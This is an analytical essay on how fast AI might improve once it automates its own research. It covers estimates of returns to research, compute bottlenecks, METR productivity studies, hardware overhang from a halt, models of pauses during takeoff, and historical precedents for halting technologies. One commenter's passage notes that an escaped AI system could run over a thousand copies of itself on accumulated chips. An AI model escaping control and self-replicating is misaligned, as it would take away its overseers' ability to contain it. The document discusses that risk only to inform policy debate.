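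Physical limits would end the k = 0.2 case long before it approached infinity. A chip can do only so many operations a second, and every task needs some minimum number of them. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on chips, which can improve at most twofold if it is already 50% efficient. Training and testing a new model also takes time. If that time could never fall below a month, it would begin to slow progress at about the fourteenth doubling, but by then software would be about 8,000 times better than at the start. The distance between today's software and its limits therefore matters, and Davidson and Houlden make it one of the main inputs to their model of an explosion.

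### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If r is above 1 and the AI workforce grows in step with its own software, research effort grows faster than research gets harder, so progress accelerates. If twice as many researchers get twice as much done, k equals 1 − 1/r, so an r of 1.25 gives k = 0.2 and an r of 0.83 gives k = −0.2. If researchers duplicate each other's work, k is closer to zero.

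Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued for an r above 1 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If a company built a system that could do all of AI research, it could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would jump immediately. To judge whether progress would then keep accelerating, they compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They found that software had probably improved faster, and concluded that, if so, AI could become dramatically more capable within months, even without new chips.

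In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares this result with a new estimate and several others, including one by Erdil and colleagues from 2024 and two that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published with Epoch AI in 2025.

| Source | Based on | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
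| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The chess figure corresponds almost exactly to k = −0.2, and Ho and Whitfill's figure for computer vision to k = 0.2. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Estimates that measure research effort by counting people may also be too high. Researchers got more computing power over the same years, and if some of the gains came from running more experiments, counting only people attributes too much of the gains to them.

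Tadepalli also thinks the standard model is too simple, because it assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. It implies that some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model has two requirements for an explosion. The range of research tasks AI can do must grow fast enough, or the tasks that still need people will slow down the research. The amount of work AI gets out of each chip must also grow fast enough, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread too thinly over all those tasks.

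Tadepalli measured the growth in what AI can do by combining METR's time horizons with an estimate of how research work divides into long and short tasks. On that estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Growth in what AI can do looks fast enough to meet its requirement, while growth in work per chip is borderline. Both requirements held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing which input matters most. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in work per chip produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

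Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured AI capability in points on Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By their calculation, the loop would sustain itself if each point made research at least 15% more productive. Between early 2025 and Opus 4.8, Claude models gained 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. That is probably an exaggeration, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% a point.

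The 9% is an average, so the gain per point may have risen recently. If productivity grew only 1.3-fold over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last eight, each of those last eight raised productivity by about 15%, which is right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

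### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If a company had a million automated researchers and no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments. The main disagreement about how fast takeoff would be is probably whether they could make up for the shortage by thinking harder.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. The more the companies shifted from people to chips in response, the more easily one can presumably replace the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated an *elasticity of substitution* of 2.58. A value above 1 means that extra thinking can make up for scarce computing,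 which makes an intelligence explosion possible on existing chips.

They then considered that experiments may have to grow with the models, since a technique that works in a small model can fail in a large one. When they counted how many nearly full-size experiments each company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

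The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Lacking better information, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues report a later estimate by Epoch AI that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the estimates from both versions could be badly off.

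Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by pointing out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This works if small experiments are informative enough, but not if experiments have to be nearly as large as the best model. A better algorithm increases the effective compute for experiments and for the best model by the same factor, so the company can run no more full-size experiments than before.

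Scarce chips could also slow progress by making new algorithms less useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the initial training of language models had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many of the best ideas help only in ever larger models, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually discover methods they could not use.

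### An eighteen-month estimate

The AI Futures Project estimates that, at full speed, it would take a year and a half to get from the automated coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff as defined here would take longer, because it ends with superintelligence, which comes later.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models those eighteen months and notes that the numbers come from the project's judgements, not from estimated parameters. In Gan's scenario, the stock of computing grows eightfold, and the same amount of computing produces research ten times as fast at the end as at the start. Nobody has observed a speed-up of that size. This year the project also added to its own model the time it takes to retrain an AI before new algorithms can help, which made very short takeoffs less likely. Eighteen months is a reasonable assumption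 for planning, made by people who have thought hard about the question, but the evidence for it is much weaker than a measured trend would be.

### How much AI speeds up the work now

Measurements of the present speed-up are better evidence, though their results conflict. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. With AI they took 19% *longer* (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had believed AI made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

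METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for ten programmers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero. The true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers had withheld some tasks from the trial to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR concluded that the results were very weak evidence for the size of the gain and began redesigning the study.

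People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median reported speed-up was threefold, but the median reported gain in the *value* of their work was only 1.4- to twofold, depending on the question's wording. AI lets people do things they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data, and these are often worth little. The respondents also recalled a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, while the trial that spring found that AI slowed programmers down. The trial involved different people doing different work, but the contrast is a reason to give the survey less weight. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

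METR (2026) also examined records of seven of its own staff using Claude Code, and estimated that the tool cut the time they needed for the tasks they used it on by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on their real gain. The effect on a whole project is smaller because AI speeds up only some of the work. If AI does 40% of a project ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the project finishes only about 1.6 times as fast.

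METR's November assessment of Anthropic avoids some of these problems because it measured how fast the models improved instead of how fast people felt they were working. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that growth on a benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as over the preceding nineteen months, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Lorica adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious obstacle to more of it over the next year.

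The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later gains, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The index also covers well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest. But Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

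If the loop were self-sustaining, progress would keep accelerating even with staff and chips held fixed. AI companies have been adding both all along, so a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. If the pace doubled once and then held steady, a capability twenty years away would arrive in ten, but if it kept doubling, the wait would be far shorter. One year of data from one company isn't enough to distinguish these two cases.

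### The slow case

In the best-known argument for gradual change, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products and getting people to adopt those products, and they think each has its own limit on how fast it can go. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Hospitals and similar organisations adopt new tools slowly because mistakes there can do serious harm. Some knowledge also comes only from experience. The makers of driverless cars had to put them on real roads to learn how they failed.

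This argument is persuasive about the economy, and it fits the forecasters' correct prediction that AI would have no large effect on GDP by now. It is less persuasive about AI research, because the companies that build the tools are also their first users and don't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding by its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Criminals can also start using AI for hacking without going through a slow procurement process.

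The point about experience also applies to AI research wherever it depends on judgement and slow feedback. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration, in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities. They also expect temporary spurts. For example, if two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, even eliminating that process's cost would only double training efficiency. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process.

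New hardware could relieve some of these shortages, but only slowly. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Faster progress would still be dangerous if it were limited to tasks whose results a computer can check, because hacking consists largely of such tasks.

### How much time people would have to react

The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months to come into force, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to August 2024. On the AI Futures Project's estimate, a law that took as long and was proposed on the day the automated coder arrived would come into force almost two years after AI had overtaken the top experts. Only laws and safeguards that were already in place, or that officials could impose within weeks, would make much difference.

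In the growth model with k = 0.2 and a first doubling of six months, software would improve about 20,000-fold in those 40 months if it met no physical limit. With k = −0.2, it would improve about 32-fold, and engineers would have longer to correct mistakes with each new generation of AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments could deal with most harms as they appeared, at least those that depend on wide adoption.

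Even a slow takeoff (k = −0.2) would not give people a century, since software would improve a thousandfold in about ten years. People also couldn't wait to see how fast takeoff would be, because fast and slow takeoffs would look similar at first. The first two doublings would take about 11 months in the fast case (k = 0.2) and about 13 months in the slow one. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and its estimate of the company's pace still ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, so it could easily miss a two-month difference. The gap would be obvious by the fifth doubling, after about 23 months in the fast case and 40 in the slow one, but by then software would be 32 times better than when takeoff began.

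## Whether holding AI back makes later progress faster

Halting AI development before takeoff looks more attractive if people might not have time to react once takeoff begins. Critics reply that a halt would only build up an overhang of unused advances, which developers could use all at once when the halt ended. The size of the overhang would depend on what could still improve during the halt.

### What improves during a century's halt

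Suppose the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, slightly longer than the 2.1 years that Hobbhahn and colleagues measured. A century contains 40 doublings, so at the end of the halt the same budget would buy about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) times as much computation. If chips stopped improving after 20 years, there would be only eight doublings, and the budget would buy 256 times as much.

Better algorithms multiply these figures, and the loss of skills or factories reduces them. The table's last column converts each result into years of AI progress at the present pace, assuming effective compute grows 27-fold a year.

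| What happens during the century | Effective compute per dollar at the end | Years of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips improve throughout | 1.1 trillion times | 8.4 |
| Chips improve for 20 years, then stop | 256 times | 1.7 |
| The same, and algorithms improve tenfold | 2,560 times | 2.4 |
| Neither chips nor algorithms improve | No change | 0 |
| Neither improves, and computing becomes four times as expensive | A quarter | −0.4 |

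The first row is an extreme case. The narrowest parts of today's transistors are only a few dozen atoms across, so chip makers can't keep shrinking them for a century, and a trillionfold gain would need a quite different kind of computer.

Even in that row, a hundred-year halt leads to a jump of only about eight years of progress, or one month for each year of the halt. Cheaper chips are a small part of why AI is advancing so quickly. Companies also spend more every year and improve their algorithms, and a halt would interrupt both. A small overhang could still be dangerous. Some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research in 2027, so with a jump of 1.7 years, developers could miss most of the remaining warning signs.

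The budget might grow too. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about seven times as large after a century, and a government in a hurry could spend a far larger share of it on chips than any company does now. Developers would also have more data, because people would have kept writing and recording for another hundred years.

Whether algorithms improve during a halt depends on how strict it is. If governments banned only large training runs, researchers could still test ideas on small computers and publish the results. To stop that, governments would have to police ordinary computer science, which is much harder than watching a few hundred data centres. A halt that stopped progress in both chips and algorithms would leave almost no overhang, apart from the larger budgets and the new data.

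Over a century, the world would also lose some of its ability to build AI. Nobody who had trained a frontier model would still be alive, and published papers leave out much of what such people know. Chip makers that lost their biggest customers might close their most advanced factories. Rebuilding them would take years and be hard to hide, so the world would have some warning. But engineers would still have the old designs and know that they worked. If people could keep using existing AI models during the halt, those models would also preserve a lot of the know-how. These losses might therefore delay a jump in AI progress but not prevent it.

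### Pauses in other technologies

If overhang is a general feature of technology, history should contain examples of it. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looks for such examples and concludes that there are none.

Heninger examined several hundred graphs from two collections. One has 135 entries, mostly on the cost and output of technologies, and the other has 21 case studies of possible sudden progress. He counted a case as overhang only if growth stopped for a reason outside the technology, such as a war or a law. Growth then had to speed up and return to its old trend because an important input had improved in the meantime. He also considered bans that governments later lifted completely.

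The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and apart from a new record in 1947 it did not really resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid progress followed. But the record never quite returned to its old trend before stalling again. The cars cost at most tens of millions of dollars, so Heninger thinks someone would have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

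Fibre-optic cables appear to fit the pattern better, with a steady trend, a pause and then a rapid recovery. But the pause had a technical cause, since each earlier generation of cable had needed one major change and the fourth needed three at once. Progress in particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. Both cases provide little evidence about what happens when a government stops a technology that could have kept improving.

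American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, is a better test in principle, because industry in general advanced a great deal while alcohol was illegal. But Heninger found no usable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap.

He also points to nuclear power, whose construction costs in the United States were falling in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of lighter rules hope costs could fall tenfold, back to where they were, but nobody expects the millionfold drop needed to catch up with the old trend.

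Heninger's search of several hundred graphs is good evidence that overhang is uncommon in the history of technology, but weak evidence of how often it follows a real halt. A graph without an outside pause can't show what follows one. Many of the graphs did contain pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but Heninger doesn't count how many of those had an outside cause. Only two of the cases he discusses in detail, land speed records and Prohibition, are clear stoppages from outside. One shows partial catch-up, and the other has no cost data.

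His explanations for why it is uncommon are more useful. Governments rarely lift a restriction completely. A ban also drives away investors quickly and talented people more slowly, but the people take longer to return. And a ban on AI would reduce demand for chips, because AI developers are among the main buyers, whereas racing drivers bought almost no jet engines and so weren't needed for the engines to improve.

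Some readers of the post objected that chips, AI's main input, would keep improving during a halt because chip makers have other customers. Engineers would also develop specialised chips, robots and testing software that a new AI system could use immediately. On this view, there are few examples because there have been few outside pauses. The objection has some force, since graphics chips improved steadily for years when people bought them mainly for video games. But AI's share of the chip market has grown since Heninger wrote, so by his reasoning a ban would now slow chip progress more.

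One reader proposed as an example the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited battleships while aircraft kept improving. After the treaties lapsed, the United States built aircraft carriers very quickly. Heninger looked into the case and found that some of the available tonnage figures were wrong by a factor of ten. The Second World War is also enough to explain the shipbuilding, even without any stored-up progress in aircraft.

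Heninger thinks overhang is plausible and would be bad, but that if governments ever lifted the ban, AI progress would more likely resume at its old speed or a slower one.

### What the dispute turns on

In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman lists several points of disagreement. One is whether a laboratory that resumed work after a halt would catch up with where it would have been or only continue at its old rate. He thinks the answer is somewhere in between, and suggests imagining a GPT-4-sized training run in 2018. If the result would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, progress depends mainly on computing power, and a long halt could end in a large jump. If it would have been much worse, developers can't skip the years of learning in between. He expects that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier.

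Successful AI products bring companies revenue, investors, recruits and data, and they help with research. A halt would interrupt all of this, so Stein-Perlman thinks it is even less realistic than it first appears that progress would fully catch up afterward.

How a halt ends may matter more than how much overhang it creates. Overhang does no harm while everyone obeys the limit, and it does much less harm if governments raise the limit in steps, with time to study the systems built at each one. The danger is a sudden end, which could happen if the law expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government abandons it in alarm at a rival's progress. Stein-Perlman also thinks that time is most useful shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, when researchers have powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what they face. If that is right, a sudden end to a halt would speed up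 progress in the period when fast progress does the most damage.

A commenter on the AI Impacts list argued that if a halt limited training but not the supply of chips, the number of copies of itself that a new or escaped system could run would keep growing throughout the halt. GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about eight, so the chips that trained it could run more than 1,000 copies.

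### New programs on old computers

Chess makes it unusually easy to separate progress in chips from progress in algorithms, because people can still run old programs on new computers and imitate an old computer by slowing a new one down. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. The blogger hippke asked how much hardware a modern program would have needed to play as well as Deep Blue.

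In *measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke simulated slower computers by running thousands of games in which Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could examine fewer and fewer positions per game. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level at roughly the speed of a 486, a home-computer chip from 1994. Hippke estimated the overhang at about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

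The 1994 date was too early. Hippke had estimated the speed of old computers from general processor ratings, but used direct measurements of Stockfish on old machines for *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). On these figures, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a good home computer of 1997. The programs sold for home computers did not reach that level until about 2006, so better algorithms made as much difference as about nine years of better chips.

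Extra computing helped the chess program Stockfish much more on slow machines than on fast ones. At the fast end, halving its computing lowered its rating by 14 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, enough for the faster version to score about 52% against the slower one. At the slow end, one halving lowered its rating by 335 points, enough for the faster version to score about 87%.

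It is harder to measure how much new chips help an old program. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke first tried Rebel 6, the descendant of a program that won a world computer championship in 1992. It lost all 1,000 of its games against a current version of Stockfish, so the match couldn't show how much worse it was. Comparing two versions of Stockfish worked better. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Good home computers became eight times as fast over the same period, which was enough to close only 30–50% of the gap.

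So if programmers had stopped work in 2013 while chip makers carried on, chess programs would have made somewhat less than half the progress they did, compared with more than half if only the chip makers had stopped.

A test of *SAT solvers* gave a similar result. These programs determine whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a long logical formula, and engineers use them for tasks such as checking chip designs. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte et al., 2020) compared solvers from 2016 and 2019 running on a 1999 computer with solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 computer. With 15 minutes for each problem, the new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one.

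### How far chess carries over

These experiments test how well a finished program runs, but the programmers needed modern computers to develop it. Stockfish's developers check each change by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far too long on the machines of 1997. Programmers limited to those machines might never have produced Stockfish 8. The nine-year overhang is therefore an upper estimate of what algorithms alone would have achieved if chips had stopped improving.

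Today's AI also depends more on hardware than Stockfish 8 does. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to play at the same level on a slow machine. Large language models would not fit in an old computer's memory.

Better evidence comes from language models themselves. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed some of the best-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much computing each saved. These improvements, together with others that other researchers had measured, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

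Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from two changes that help more in larger training runs. The more important was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In small runs, the LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extrapolate that it would have needed about 77 times as much at the scale of training runs in 2017.

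If this holds for future ideas, limiting the size of training runs would also slow the growth in what algorithms can do, and the overhang would be smaller than a separate count of chips and algorithms suggests. But the finding is also worrying, because during a halt researchers could test a new design only in small runs, where it might look like an eightfold improvement. The first company to use it at full scale afterward might gain far more, and nobody would have known beforehand how large the jump would be.

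### A year's pause during takeoff

In Gan's model of the eighteen months after the automated coder, unused computing power, which has so far looked like a danger, can also help with safety. A laboratory's stock of computing doubles every six months whether or not it does any capability research. At full speed, the laboratory uses half its computing for that research. If it starts a year late, it has four times as much computing, so it needs only an eighth of the total to do the same research. It can then repeat its original path month by month, exactly a year late, with three-eighths of its computing freed for other uses.

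If the laboratory spends the year of waiting entirely on safety research and later gives safety all the spare computing too, the modelled risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%. If safety research is about 30% less productive than Gan assumes, the risk falls to 8%. Customers would get no service for 30 months. Like the eighteen months, these percentages are based on judgement, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The laboratory would also have to hold back computing power that it could use to go faster. With a rival close behind, it would probably do so only under an enforced rule.

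In a separate, more surprising result, a one-year pause at the start of takeoff lowers the modeled risk from 75% to about 70%, even though the laboratory learns nothing about safety and does not hold back afterward. The risk falls despite the rapid catch-up that critics of a pause expect. The laboratory resumes with half of a now much larger stock of computing. In the model, four times the computing makes research twice as fast, so the laboratory completes the remaining research in about 11 months instead of 18 and finishes only five months late.

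An early one-year pause lowers the risk because the laboratory waits while its model is fairly safe, then moves through the more dangerous ones faster. In Gan's sum of the monthly hazard over the whole period, the year of waiting adds 0.028, and the shorter time spent with later, stronger models removes 0.201. That reduction hardly changes if the pause begins later, but waiting becomes more dangerous as the current model gets stronger. The two effects cancel out for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk. A steady slowdown from which the laboratory learns nothing also raises the risk, because it spends more time with every model, including the most dangerous. Limiting research to 7.7% of computing, which also delays the end of takeoff by a year, raises the risk by about five percentage points.

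The benefit of the pause depends on how danger varies with speed. Gan assumes that step hazard per month rises in proportion to the speed of progress. Doubling the speed then doubles that hazard but halves the time each advance takes, so each advance carries the same total danger at any speed. This assumption may be too favourable to the pause, since testers who have half as long to examine each new system will probably miss more of its faults. If step hazard per month rose with the square of the speed and the rest of the model stayed the same, the pause would *raise* the risk to about 78%. The pause would make no difference to the risk if the hazard rose with about the 1.6th power of speed, and nobody knows whether the true power is higher or lower.

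Growing computing power also makes a pause harder to enforce. In a companion model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a rival six months behind a paused leader would need a year to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six months once the pause had lasted two years.

None of this was meant for a hundred-year halt. Doubling every six months for a century would mean an absurd 200 doublings, and the laboratory in the model resumes work after a year with its staff and skills intact. Over a century, the model's hazard for waiting also depends heavily on whether safety research continues. If people kept using systems as capable as the automated coder and learned nothing about making them safer, that hazard would add up to a 94% chance of catastrophe before anyone built anything stronger. If safety research continued at the model's normal rate, the chance would be under 3%.

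## Whether a halt could last: proposals, precedents and models

A permanent halt would never release its overhang, but hardly anyone who wants a halt is asking for even a century. Most proposals call for a halt lasting a decade, a few decades, or until some condition is met, and past agreements give little reason to expect one to last longer.

### What people are asking for

The employees who signed the July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes "pacing" to mean controlling when developers, in one country or everywhere, build AI above a given level of capability. The signatories didn't ask for a slowdown yet, or propose a date or length for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they don't want a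 pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

They also disagree about what the tools might be for. In the comments that thezvi collected, one OpenAI employee thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban, while another promised to fight to ensure "we don't pause forever". Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too soft. Its signatories wanted time to "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight", and he doubted that either would do much against self-improving machines.

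Others have since asked for more specific steps. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a pacing agreement at once and to cooperate until safety research had clearly overtaken the race for capability. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI talks with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

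The most detailed plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, so the whole delay is ten years.

In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo explains that Plan A's pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved *alignment*, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

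The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why it doesn't aim for a longer delay. He thinks that if the two countries did nothing for fifty years, the deal would probably fall apart and leave everyone where they started. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until dangerous AI no longer needed a large data centre. And there would be more time for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that AI might prevent. He writes that the last concern, taken alone, would allow a somewhat longer wait than the others, but "it's still decades and not centuries".

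Some people want a longer delay. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred either Plan S, a stricter alternative in the same scenario that aims for more than 25 years, or tight limits on the supply of computing, which the commenter thought could often gain 15 to 30 years on their own. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a worldwide "Halt" until researchers have "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophe. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades of research. Scher and other MIRI researchers have also drafted a treaty that might have to last for decades.

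Yudkowsky and Soares want an open-ended ban. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says they think even today's geniuses aren't clever enough to solve alignment, so people should use the time to find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave the problem to the enhanced researchers. Carlsmith expects most versions of this to take more than a decade.

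| Proposal | Length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None given, and no halt requested yet | Not stated |
| State lawmakers' letter | None given | Safety research overtakes capability |
| Plan A | Ten years' delay, including a five-year pause | Enough progress on alignment |
| Limits on computing | 15–30 years | Not stated |
| Plan S | More than 25 years | Left open |
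| Barnett and Scher's Halt | Potentially decades | Justified confidence in safety |
| Future of Life Institute's call | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban | Open-ended | Enhanced humans solve alignment |

None of these people calls for a century-long halt. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, the closest anyone comes is one of its authors, who imagined a 100-year ban only to argue that even then most people would probably not have enhanced intelligence within 60 years. An open-ended ban could last a century if the research took that long. But the agreement would then have to outlive everyone who signed it, and none of the ban's supporters has explained how to get such an agreement. Barnett and Scher themselves list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a Halt.

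### Earlier halts

Scientists and governments have held back technologies before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some of these experiments would have given bacteria antibiotic resistance that they didn't naturally have. No law enforced the request, but scientists seem to have complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it in February 1975 with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Regulators relaxed such rules over the following years as the dangers came to look smaller.

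This example comes closest to what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want, since the researchers themselves asked for the pause and used it to write rules. But they were few and wanted only a short delay, and hardly anyone stood to make a fortune by ignoring the pause.

Nuclear testing was harder to stop. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended their tests in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty has lasted much longer than the suspension did, partly because it let them go on testing underground. France and China didn't sign, and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. The 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests has never come into force, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then.

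The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it gave nobody the power to inspect. Carlsmith cites it as a warning, because the Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992, and until then the list of member countries made the ban look more successful than it was.

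One scientist was enough to break the restraint on human germline editing, which makes genetic changes that a child can pass on. The organisers of an international summit declared in December 2015 that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a pregnancy before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and most researchers continued to hold back. The norm has worked fairly well, but if a team broke a similar norm on AI by building an uncontrollable superintelligence, there might be nobody in a position to punish it.

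Alexander points to two recent failures of arms control between rivals. The American–Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, START and New START, lasted a few decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the last one expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years before the United States left. If half of all such agreements lasted thirty years and their yearly risk of collapse stayed constant, only about one in ten would last a hundred.

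The Geneva Protocol, in which governments agreed in 1925 not to use chemical or biological weapons in war, is a century old and still in force. It has probably prevented some attacks, but Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although both had joined. The protocol also didn't stop countries from making the weapons, and a halt on AI would be of little use if it forbade only the use of superintelligence.

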